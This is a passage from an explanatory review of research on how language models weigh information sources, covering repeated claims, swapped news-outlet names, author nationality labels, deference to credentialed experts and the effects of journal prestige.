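Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving any facts to choose between. They compared the answers with the models' behaviour on 15 contrasts, such as government against newspaper or high circulation against low, for a total of 195 cases across the 13 models. In 139 cases, the stated preference matched the behaviour in direction and was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, it went in the opposite direction. For example, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B sided with younger people over older ones, but both chose older people as more credible when asked directly.

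The difference in strength is partly due to the design, since a question that contains only two names gives the model nothing else to respond to. The reversals matter more because they occurred mostly in models whose behaviour had been unusual, so the models looked more alike in their stated preferences than in their behaviour. Agreement between the models' rankings, measured by Kendall's *W* (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.77 for stated preferences and 0.59 for behaviour.

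For audits like Yang and Menczer's, this means that a stated rating gets the direction of a preference wrong in about one case in five, and may exaggerate its size even when the direction is right. Wan and colleagues had found an even weaker link for the texts themselves. When models rated how convincing an extract was from 1 to 5, the scores bore little relation to how often it won.

### Why repetition overturned the ranking

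A model might side with two social media users who contradict a government agency either because there are two of them or because their claim appears twice. Schuster and colleagues separated these explanations with three arrangements, each setting social media users against one government table. The last column gives the average change in SP, in percentage points, compared with one user against one agency.

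| Arrangement | Users making the claim | Times the table appears | Change in SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user, same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice, even if the same user had supplied both copies. They kept the government's answer when the table appeared once under two users' names. This is nearly the reverse of the rule for the two blogs, where only an independent second source added evidence. However, two names above one table could be read as a joint statement rather than two separate reports.

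Although the ranking was consistent across models, repetition overturned it because repetition had a much larger effect than the labels. In Gemma 3 4B, the government's advantage over a social media user was 3.4 points, while repetition moved the result by 33.2 points. The labels still had some influence, since repetition had its strongest effect when neither side had a source. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable when they have heard it before, but their experiment doesn't establish what happens inside the models.

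The researchers added an instruction telling the models to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility, and disregard simple repetition. This moved every model family back towards its original preferences, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking.

### Training a model to ignore copies

The researchers had more success with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They used two copies of Gemma 3 4B. One, the teacher, stayed fixed. The other, the student, learned to give the same answers as the teacher even when a table appeared twice. Training minimised this quantity:

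Loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student; no repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student; repetition for the student only)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher gives answer A a probability of *p* and the student gives it *q*, then D = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). Suppose the teacher sees each table once and gives the registry's answer a probability of 0.60, while the student sees the social media user's table twice and gives the registry's answer 0.30. D is then about 0.19. If the student learns to give 0.55 instead, D falls to about 0.005. The first term of the loss keeps the student's ordinary preferences from drifting during this training.

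The training examples contained only newspapers and people, and the test contained only governments and social media users. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the repetition effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference. Both figures come from the comparison between a government and an unnamed source, where the repetition effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.55 and the preference for the government fell from 29.6 to 21.5. The combination therefore worked on types of source absent from the training examples, though the researchers tried it on only one small model.

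The method makes a model more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because the student inherits the teacher's preferences, including any for popular sources. The training also brought the results for two users with separate tables closer to those for two users sharing one. This is an improvement if one user copied the other, but if both checked the facts independently, the student may now give the second user too little weight.

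### Tests on newer models

The closest tests of newer models are not direct replications because they change the design. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, attributed the claims to invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. No second document contradicted the claims. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

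| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three outlets, with a note that all copied one story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 62% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 0% |

Copies of a report from different outlets strongly affected the two small models, and a note telling them about the copying made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a single report 64% of the time and three copies 76% of the time, but the increase was not statistically significant. It was the only model that consistently acted on the note, but it overcorrected and never accepted the copied report. Three copies provide as much evidence as the report itself, so dropping from 64% to zero makes little sense. Its answers were more coherent when it could also reply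 "Unsure", which it did for 89% of single reports and for every set of copies with the note.

Copies from a single outlet did not sway Llama 3.2 3B here, although it was one of the models that reversed its preference when one user's table appeared twice. The repetition effect evidently depends on the task, as *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) also suggests. In that study, models read five simulated social media feeds, with one statement appearing in every feed, and then rated statements for truth from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the rating by about one point in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B, by only 0.1 in Llama 3.1 8B, and not at all in GPT-5-nano. Three of those four models were also in the table experiment, where repetition changed every model's preference.

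*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repeating a claim changed fewer answers when a model had already read one document on each side than when the claim contradicted only what the model had learned in training.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the names of 132 real news sites. Each model answered a numerical question, was told that a site had given a different number, and answered again. The size of the revision had almost no correlation with the site's expert reliability rating (0.03) and only slightly more with its popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones than older and smaller models. These results are compatible with models ranking governments above newspapers and individuals, because every source here was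 a news site. They suggest that a model can respond to the type of source without distinguishing reliable newspapers from unreliable ones.

Part of the problem was that the models relied too little on their own judgments of the sites. When they had to rate each site before revising an answer, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the experts', and the size of their revisions correlated at only 0.46 with their own ratings.

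### How far the results apply

The ranking of source types comes from models older than those now in use. They read short tables in English and answered by choosing one of two letters, without step-by-step reasoning. An assistant that reads whole articles and reasons before it answers may detect that two pages share a source, or that one of them gives the method behind its figure. Tone and layout, which the tables were designed to exclude, may also affect its answer.

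Fictional facts also remove the influence of what a model already believes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found, in more than ten million trials with twelve models, that a proposed answer was more persuasive if the model already considered it likely. Metales and colleagues saw the same effect with familiar facts. After three copies, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted between 16% and 31% of falsehoods about these facts, compared with at least 76% for invented people. But they accepted true updates to the familiar facts about as rarely, at 11% to 39%. Repetition and source labels therefore probably matter most on obscure or recent questions, where a model knows little. Invented newspapers also lack the track records and politics of real outlets.

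## Experiments that change the outlet named on a news story

Real outlets differ in both reputation and what they publish, so counting which ones a model chooses can't show whether it responds to the names or the articles. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 to support or rebut political claims using ten named outlets. Overall, the models cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN most, and Fox News, the *New York Post* and the *Washington Examiner* very little. The models may have treated the left-leaning names as more trustworthy, or drawn on more relevant coverage from those outlets. Most of the headlines the models cited did not exist.

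Swapping the outlet names on two articles can show whether a model chooses between them by content or by name. Suppose a model reads one article from Vox and one from *National Review* about Donald Trump's position on abortion, and chooses the Vox article. The researchers then exchange the names. The model will choose the same text again if it chose for content, but will switch to the other text, now labeled Vox, if it chose for the name. Only the names have changed, so any systematic change in the choices comes from them. Most such experiments also include a version with no names and vary the order of the articles.

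### Choosing which story to publish

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. All date from 2024 or early 2025, and ten are small enough for researchers to run themselves. The news experiments used 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right.

The researchers first measured models' preferences among outlets in two ways. In the direct test, a model saw two outlets' names and ranked them by journalistic standards. In the indirect test, it played a news editor and chose which of two short stories to publish. ChatGPT had written 25 pairs of stories, each pair on one topic, such as a Chicago concert cut short by rain. The researchers attached different outlet names to the same stories and recorded how often each outlet won. If names had no effect, every outlet would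 win about half the time.

The standard deviation of these winning percentages measures the strength of a model's preferences. It is zero if every outlet wins equally often, and about 29 if the model always follows one strict ranking of the 60 outlets. When asked directly, seven of the twelve models scored above 28, so their rankings were almost perfectly consistent. When choosing between stories, none scored above 21.1. GPT-4.1 Mini's score, for example, fell from 29.0 to 18.1. The order of the outlets also differed between the two tests, much more for some models than for others. Schuster and colleagues had found similar gaps between stated preferences and behaviour in tests with invented sources.

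Khan and colleagues then turned to real journalism. They collected 3,855 news events from AllSides, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. The model again played an editor and chose the article that best met journalistic standards, which the prompt described as being well written, informative and unbiased. There were six conditions:

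- The model saw titles and text but no outlet names.
- It saw the correct names as well.
- It saw the correct names and an instruction to disregard its preconceptions about outlets.
- In three swaps, the researchers exchanged names between political groups, such as left and right.

Most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often than the others even when the outlet names were hidden, so the articles produced some of the skew. Showing the names widened the gap. When right-leaning articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, models chose them more often. Khan and colleagues conclude that the names mattered most. The skew that remained without names could reflect a bias against conservative arguments, or the right-leaning articles in this collection may have been less informative or more one-sided, which the prompt instructed the models to penalise.

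The instruction to disregard preconceptions had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Yet the same models could follow other instructions about what to weigh. In a separate experiment where they chose between Amazon sellers offering the same product, telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price raised its choice of the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. Unlike a price, which is given in the prompt, an outlet's reputation comes from what the model has already learned, and the model may not be able to detect how much that reputation has influenced its assessment of an article.

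Smaller models from the same companies chose more evenly among left, centre and right. This isn't evidence that they are fairer, because a model that can't tell the articles apart will also choose evenly. In the shopping version of the indirect test, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B had a standard deviation of exactly zero across 70 retail sites. A model that always picked the first option would produce the same result.

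### Journals, handles and word counts

The same method shows that models can give a source's name more or less weight depending on the subject. Khan and colleagues had ChatGPT write two paraphrases of an academic paper's title and abstract, attached a different journal or conference to each, and asked models to choose one for a university reading list. The models chose the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Such an adjustment is desirable if authority is limited to a field. It was imperfect, since models ranked the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* above a specialist machine translation workshop for papers on computational linguistics. Models also adjusted less for news, perhaps because most outlets cover every subject.

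Models did not always recognise the same source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the account name @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that where a model does connect names that look alike, an impostor could benefit from a trusted outlet's reputation by using a similar name.

They also tested whether the news rankings arise because models favour outlets whose names often appear near words about good journalism. In ten large collections of training text, they counted the documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. This rules out frequency alone as the explanation, but the count for Fox News includes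 documents that accuse it of violating journalistic standards as well as those that praise it. What the documents say about each outlet could still explain the rankings, and experiments that change the training itself are a better way to test this.

### Citing one of two articles

In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how models choose a source to cite when answering a question, a more common task for an assistant than choosing an article to publish. They built 1,340 questions from news events of 2024. Each came with two passages of about 89 words, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, and the model had to cite exactly one. In one case, CNN Business and Fox Business both reported that the American economy had added 216,000 jobs in December, so either citation would have supported the answer equally well. Human annotators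 judged the two passages equally relevant in 94% of the 50 questions they checked.

The researchers measured the skew with a citation preference index:

Index = 100 × (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations)

An index of zero means equal treatment, and +100 means the model cited only left-leaning articles. In the swapped condition, "left" still refers to the article's original outlet. If the articles' text contributes *t* to the index and the outlet names contribute *n*, the index should be *t* + *n* with the correct names and *t* − *n* with the names swapped. The last column shows *n*, which is half the difference between the two conditions.

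| Model | Correct names | No names | Swapped names | Effect of names (*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 7.0 |

All five models favoured left-leaning articles, and names contributed to the skew in every one. But the effects were modest. Even Qwen2.5 14B's index of 10.6 means it gave 55.3% of its citations to left-leaning articles and 44.7% to right-leaning ones. The paper's title also doesn't fit GPT-4o, whose text effect, *t*, was 5.9, nearly twice the effect of the names. GPT-4o still leaned slightly left after the names were swapped, although Dai and colleagues write that the swap almost completely reversed the skew. A full reversal would have taken it from 9.2 to −9.2. Their confidence intervals come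 from running the same questions five times, so they don't show how much the results would change with a different set of news events.

The wording of the question mattered far more than the outlet names. The researchers had GPT-4o write new questions based on only the left-leaning or only the right-leaning article. Qwen2.5 14B's index was 28.5 for questions based on the left-leaning article and −21.5 for those based on the right-leaning one. Some of this difference is appropriate, because a question written from one article will usually fit that article better.

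These slanted questions also changed how names affected some models. Dai and colleagues say that the original pattern held, and it did for questions based on left-leaning articles. For questions based on right-leaning articles, however, Llama 3.1 8B's index rose from −17.9 to −10.5 after the swap, meaning that articles from left-leaning outlets gained citations when they carried right-leaning names. GPT-4o mini showed a smaller change in the same direction. These two models may have favored outlets whose politics matched those implied by the question. If so, a conservative and a liberal asking about the same event could receive citations chosen by different standards.

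Conventional search programs, which rank documents by how well they match a query, showed little skew on the same articles, with indexes from −2.8 to 1.6. The left-leaning preference in this experiment therefore came from the language models' choices, though audits of deployed assistants also have to account for which documents the search step supplies. Two instructions to avoid bias, one of which told the model to analyse each document's political bias before answering, made the skew worse in nearly every case.

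The models could identify the outlets' political leanings from their names. GPT-4o did so with 99.8% accuracy, compared with 63.6% when it had only an article's text, where guessing would give 50%. This comparison overstates the difference between the two skills. The correct answer for each article was its outlet's AllSides rating, so the name test mainly required recalling that rating. In the text test, failing to tell whether a neutral report about job numbers came from CNN or Fox counted as an error.

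### Judging an article's slant

An outlet's name can also change how a model classifies an article's political leaning. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to classify articles as left, centre or right, coded as −1, 0 and 1. Each model classified each article once without an outlet name and once under each of nine names, including the *Guardian*, the BBC and Breitbart. A name's effect is the difference between the scores with and without it. The main experiment used 4,500 articles and six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

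In all six models, outlet names tended to move the classification towards the outlet's known leaning. Park and Kim scored the size of the shifts and their agreement with the outlets' leanings separately, each from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 had the smallest shifts, at 0.27, but their direction was fairly predictable, at 0.53. Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.44 for size and 0.61 for direction. Larger models generally reacted more strongly, as did models given the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

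It is partly reasonable for an outlet's name to affect the models' answers, because when an article's text gives few clues to its slant, knowing that it appeared in Breitbart is useful evidence. In a second collection, where people had labelled individual articles as extremely one-sided or not, names changed the models' answers more often for articles labelled as not extremely one-sided. This is consistent with sensible use of a weak clue, but it also means that a fair report from a partisan outlet is especially likely to be misjudged.

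The researchers then invented outlet names by combining parts of real ones, as in "Millennial Times", or by asking GPT-4.1 for fictional names that sounded politically biased. Right-sounding combinations moved Qwen2.5 72B's classifications 0.45 to the right on average, and left-sounding ones moved them 0.28 to the left. For Llama 3.3 70B, the shifts were 0.19 to the right and 0.03 to the left. These outlets had never published anything, so the models were reacting to what the words in the names suggested.

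Outlet names also affected summaries. When Park and Kim added an outlet's name, the share of people and organisations that Mistral Small's summaries presented negatively changed by 15.9 percentage points on average. The model's output was partly random, so summarising the same article again might have produced some of that change. In a small check with ten articles, four of five readers each saw a different political stance in summaries written under different names more than half the time. Instead of writing a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes replied that the article's position didn't match the outlet. Every experiment that swaps labels has this weakness, because an implausible pairing can reveal that something is wrong.

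Unlike the other researchers, Park and Kim found an instruction that seemed to help. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the prompt repeatedly, using the bias scores as feedback, and it grew from 550 to 2,969 characters. The unsuccessful instructions had mostly told models to be unbiased, while this one gave a procedure for examining an article's own signs of slant. The combined bias score for Qwen2.5 72B fell from 0.53 to 0.28. Almost all of the improvement was in the direction score, which fell from 0.61 to 0.09, while the size of the shifts fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. Outlet names still moved the classifications nearly as far, but no longer towards the outlets' leanings. With the same prompt, Gemma 2 27B's shifts became much smaller, falling from 0.48 to 0.18, but their direction remained almost as predictable, a difference between the models that a developer would miss by checking only the combined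 score.

### Revealing an author's nationality

A label can change a judgment without affecting credibility. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, from vaccine mandates to Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings in total. One condition gave no author. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

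When no author was named, the models' average agreement with the statements was generally above 90%, whichever model had written them. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 percentage points in DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 in Grok 2 and 2.6 in o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 was not statistically significant. The effect depended on the topic, and the researchers did not see it on environmental questions. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 23.2 points on statements about the war in Ukraine but rose by 1.2 on the war in Gaza.

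DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and at 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanations suggest the score fell because a Chinese author would be expected to support Beijing's position. Grok 2 gave a statement supporting universal public healthcare 95% with an unspecified author and 0% with an American one, because the proposal didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale argue that the models evaluated each statement from the viewpoint expected of its author. If so, the models were judging whether the opinion fit the author rather than whether the author was trustworthy. This is a poor way to assess an argument, and it most disadvantages dissidents, whose opinions by definition don't match their government's.

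More recent models still react to authorship labels, though less uniformly. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) had three current models grade texts labelled as the work of different people or AI models. The share of a grader's bias that stayed the same from text to text ranged from 19% to 62%. In an earlier study by the same author, Claude raised its score for a text about chess by 0.77 when the label credited a rival model, while Gemini lowered its score for an economics text by 0.28. Effects with opposite signs can cancel out in an average, so an audit may find no average bias even when labels have large effects on the scores of individual texts.

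### When favouring a name is reasonable

These swaps don't show that models give too much weight to an outlet's name, since some preference for outlets with better records is justified. The outlets in Khan and colleagues' news experiments also differ in more than politics. The left-leaning group includes the Associated Press, while the right-leaning group includes Breitbart, the *Epoch Times*, and the opinion pages of Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. A model that ranked outlets only by accuracy could therefore favour the left-leaning group. The researchers take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable.

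This defence is stronger for some tasks than others. An outlet's record helps a model estimate whether a report is accurate, because accuracy often isn't visible in the text. The record is less relevant to whether the report is well written, which the model can judge from the text. The defence also can't justify the reactions to outlets that Park and Kim invented. For real outlets, researchers could test it as they could for stated ratings, by comparing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equal accuracy rates.

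Even then, choices alone would be weak evidence of how much weight the model gave each name. Suppose one outlet is right 90% of the time and another 89%, and the model knows nothing else about their reports. If it can choose only one outlet per event, it should choose the 90% outlet every time, even over 3,855 events. A tiny, justified difference in trust can therefore produce completely one-sided choices. To find out whether a model overreacts to names, researchers need to measure its confidence as well as its choices.

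In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave small fact-checking models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labelled as coming from a source of high, medium, low or unknown trust. They then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the texts or the sources' names. In their view, such labels should affect a model's confidence and whether it searches for more evidence, but the evidence itself should determine the verdict. Confidence and searching almost always changed as intended. But the verdict also changed in 4% to 23% of cases for versions of Qwen3, and in up to 50% for another model trained for fact-checking, counting only answers given with at least 70% confidence before or after the swap.

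The rule is too strict when sources contradict each other. If the labour office reports a rise in restaurant jobs and a blog reports a fall, a reader who learns that the blog is the reliable one should change their verdict. Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible, and most of the changes they found were to or from "not enough information", which is often a reasonable response to weaker sources. Stating their rule in the prompt raised one model's rate of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 20.0%. Nearly all of those changes also involved "not enough information". That prompt also advised the model not to commit itself when it had only low-trust evidence.

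Some reversals are much harder to defend. A trained version of Qwen3 4B judged, with 95% confidence, that mourners at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis had not practised social distancing. When the researchers changed the label on a single Facebook post from low to high trust, the model judged the claim false, again with 95% confidence. Its odds went from at least 19 to 1 in favour to at least 19 to 1 against, a change by a factor of at least 361. If the post was worthless as evidence under the first label, justifying that change would require a source that is right more than 99.7% of the time. The new verdict was correct, but no ordinary "high trust" label could justify so large a change.

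Removing names would prevent such overreactions, and it is a good idea for some tasks. In *AI evaluates texts without bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release about their study, Germani and Spitale recommend hiding authors' identities from models that evaluate texts, and running the same question with and without the source to reveal any bias. Dai and colleagues reject removing names from news, because without them a model may be more likely to cite unreliable or deliberately planted information. The two recommendations are compatible because an essay contains the argument a grader needs to assess, while a news report contains claims that readers can't check from the text.

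## Experiments on deference to experts, institutions and journals

Most people can't check a clinical trial or a news report themselves, so they rely on its source. "Trusting science" can mean relying on a journal's name, on a credentialed person or institution, or on converging evidence, which is many separate studies reaching the same result. These often conflict. A famous journal can publish a fraudulent paper, and a professor can hold a view that nearly every study in the field contradicts. Converging evidence is usually the best guide of the three because separate studies confirm a result independently, while copies of a blog post don't. Most experiments on language models have instead tested reliance on journal names and on credentialed people or institutions.

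### When an expert endorses the wrong answer

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested deference to people with credentials. It gave 11 small and medium-sized open models multiple-choice questions from four collections, one in algebra, one in law and two in medicine. Each model answered every question once on its own and eight times with an added line saying, without reasons, that someone thought a particular answer was right. That person held one of four ranks, which in algebra ranged from high-school student to professor, and endorsed either the correct answer or a wrong one.

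The researchers measured changes in accuracy and entropy. Entropy is lowest when a model puts all its probability on one option, so a fall in entropy means greater confidence. The clearest pattern came from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which correctly answered 54.3% of the medical exam questions in MedQA without help.

| Person endorsing an answer | Accuracy change, correct endorsement (points) | Accuracy change, wrong endorsement (points) | Entropy change, wrong endorsement |
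|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | +0.131 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | +0.110 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | −0.261 |

Only the physician's wrong answers made the model more confident. The first-year student's correct answers reduced accuracy, perhaps because the model treated a beginner's opinion as a reason to choose a different answer.

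The physician's influence would help the model if physicians were usually right. Accuracy was 92.4% when the physician endorsed the correct answer and 18.7% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. If physicians are right with probability *p*, the model's expected accuracy is 0.924*p* + 0.187(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.543 once *p* passes 0.48. A real physician should easily do better than that on a medical exam.

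Mammen and colleagues were surprised that the models were most susceptible in algebra, since it is such an objective subject. But the models' unaided accuracy in algebra was 18% to 36%, and guessing among five options gives 20%, so they had little knowledge to abandon. The researchers read each answer directly from the model's probabilities, so the four reasoning models never wrote out any reasoning. Comparisons with unaided accuracy are also unreliable for some models. Qwen2.5 14B gained 11.4 points in algebra when a professor endorsed a wrong answer. A wrong hint can't supply the right answer, so the added endorsement must have changed how the model handled the question.

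Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and let them answer trivia questions in their own words. In seven of the models, a note that began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. Among the five open models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified" wording changed the most, so these models were responding to how authoritative the note sounded.

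In most models, the note had more effect than a user who claimed to be a domain expert and gave the same wrong answer. Developers increasingly train models not to agree with users' mistakes, but Kumar and Chopra conclude that this training doesn't necessarily protect against misleading sources. "Verified source" identifies no person, journal or study, so their experiment tested a bare claim to authority. Anyone can make that claim on a web page, so deferring to it is harder to defend than deferring to a physician.

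### Experts, friends and other models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compared how language models respond to the same answer when it is attributed to experts, friends or other language models. Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 each answered 900 yes-or-no questions, divided equally among reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. The prompt included an answer attributed to one, three, five or nine experts, friends or other models. That answer was randomly chosen to be correct half the time, so it gave the models no useful information. The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer. For questions asked without advice, it gives the range across the four models.

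| Type of question | No advice | Nine other models wrong | Nine experts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models. The experts' influence on reading comprehension is hard to justify, because the models had the relevant passage and could check the answer. On moral questions, the expert label added 25 points to the error rate, compared with 21 and 24 on the other two types. The models therefore gave experts about as much extra weight on moral questions as on factual ones, although expertise usually does less to settle moral questions.

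It is less clear that the models gave experts too much weight overall. On the reading questions, nine mistaken experts typically multiplied Llama's odds on the wrong answer by about 2,900, compared with 40 for nine other models and 10 for nine friends. If nine real experts were each right 80% of the time and worked independently, their agreement would justify multiplying the odds by 4⁹, or about 262,000. Their agreement would deserve much less weight if they had all learned the answer from the same textbook, and the prompt gave no information about that.

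Bajaj and Tiganj then had one human and one language model give opposite answers. When the human was described as an expert, the tested models changed only 7% to 13% of their original answers, but 81% to 95% of those changes favoured the expert, depending on the type of question. When the human was described as a friend, only 28% to 40% of the changes favoured the friend. A claimed expert therefore has much less influence when another source disagrees, even if that source is only another model.

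### Authority and the strength of evidence

The experts in these experiments gave no evidence. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) varied the source and the evidence separately. Four models (Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o) rated 12 health claims from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each model then wrote a claim contradicting its own position, and the researchers presented this claim with a named source and a description of a study.

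They used four levels of authority and four of evidence:

- **Authority:** an anonymous Reddit user, a registered dietitian, an epidemiology professor at Johns Hopkins University, and the World Health Organization (WHO).
- **Evidence:** a pilot study of 24 people with no control group, a survey of 380, a ten-year study of 12,400, and a randomised trial of 8,200 that three laboratories had replicated.

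The authority levels test trust in people and institutions. The evidence levels come closer to testing trust in converging evidence, because the highest includes independent replication. But the models saw only a one-sentence description of each study. Their responsiveness, which the researchers call *trust elasticity*, is

TE = *d* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) / (*a* × *e*)

*s*₀ and *s*₁ are the ratings before and after the counter-claim, and *a* and *e* are the levels of authority and evidence, each from 1 to 4. The sign *d* is +1 if the first rating was 4 or lower and −1 if it was higher. TE is therefore positive when the model's rating moves towards the counter-claim and negative when it moves away from it.

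One cell of this grid paired the Reddit user with the pilot study. The initial claim was that static stretching before intense exercise has no performance benefit. Llama's rating of this claim fell from 7 (strongly agree, *s*₀) to 1 (strongly disagree, *s*₁) after the counter-claim. This gives TE = −1 × (1 − 7) / (1 × 1) = 6, the highest possible score. If the WHO and the replicated trial had caused the same reversal, the denominator would have been 4 × 4 and the score would have been 0.375.

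The formula therefore makes large shifts caused by strong sources look small. The models' average TE on four clearly false claims was between 0.02 and 0.26, which Qi and Lerman describe as near-immunity. Yet they also report that the WHO's name moved ratings by one to two points towards such claims, including the claim that 5G signals break bonds in human DNA. Their figures for individual claims show that Qwen barely moved on three of the four. A small shift would be reasonable if the WHO really had endorsed one of these claims and cited a replicated trial. But these endorsements contradicted well-established science, so the models should also have doubted that they were genuine.

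On absolutist claims, such as that walking more than 7,500 steps a day has no additional benefit, the WHO's authority probably made the models easier to persuade. Qi and Lerman conclude in their appendix that greater authority increased the models' resistance to counter-claims on these topics, based on a graph in which ratings fell as authority rose. But the graph omits the sign *d*, and the models had initially agreed with most of these claims, so a falling rating meant that the counter-claim was working. With the sign included, average TE was positive in all four models, from 0.14 to 0.73.

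Authority compensated for weak evidence most clearly in GPT-4o. When the evidence was only the pilot study or the survey, GPT-4o moved further for the professor or the WHO than for the Reddit user or the dietitian in 75% of comparisons. The other models did so in 34% to 46%.

### Journal names and citation counts

The prestige of the cited publication had almost no effect on whether models accepted a claim in the largest test of the question. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, on true and false claims with real or fabricated citations to publications at four levels of prestige.

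Having a citation at all mattered more. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 points, although a model that trusted citations should have accepted those claims more readily. In Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, fabricated citations also reduced errors on false claims, so these three models apparently became more suspicious of claims that came with a citation. Their suspicion was partly reasonable, because half of the citations came from the wrong field.

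Prestige had more influence when models judged researchers or manuscripts. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the journal a candidate had published in counted 5.7 times as much as their university. Publishing in *Nature* instead of a little-known open-access journal raised scores by 1.7 points for candidates from MIT and 2.1 for those from a less prestigious university. The ratio may not apply to journals that differ less in prestige. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that identical manuscripts received lower quality scores when their authors came from less prestigious institutions.

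Such preferences could affect what gets published. According to *Same Text, Different Filename*, leading economics journals began using an AI tool in 2026 to check the technical quality of submissions. Khurana and colleagues found almost no effect of prestige, possibly because source labels matter less when a model already knows whether a claim is true. The effect also depends on the topic, as in Khan and colleagues' reading-list experiment.

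Models also tend to recommend highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that the real ones had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the same fields. Earlier experiments summarised in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) found the same preference, along with one for prestigious journals.

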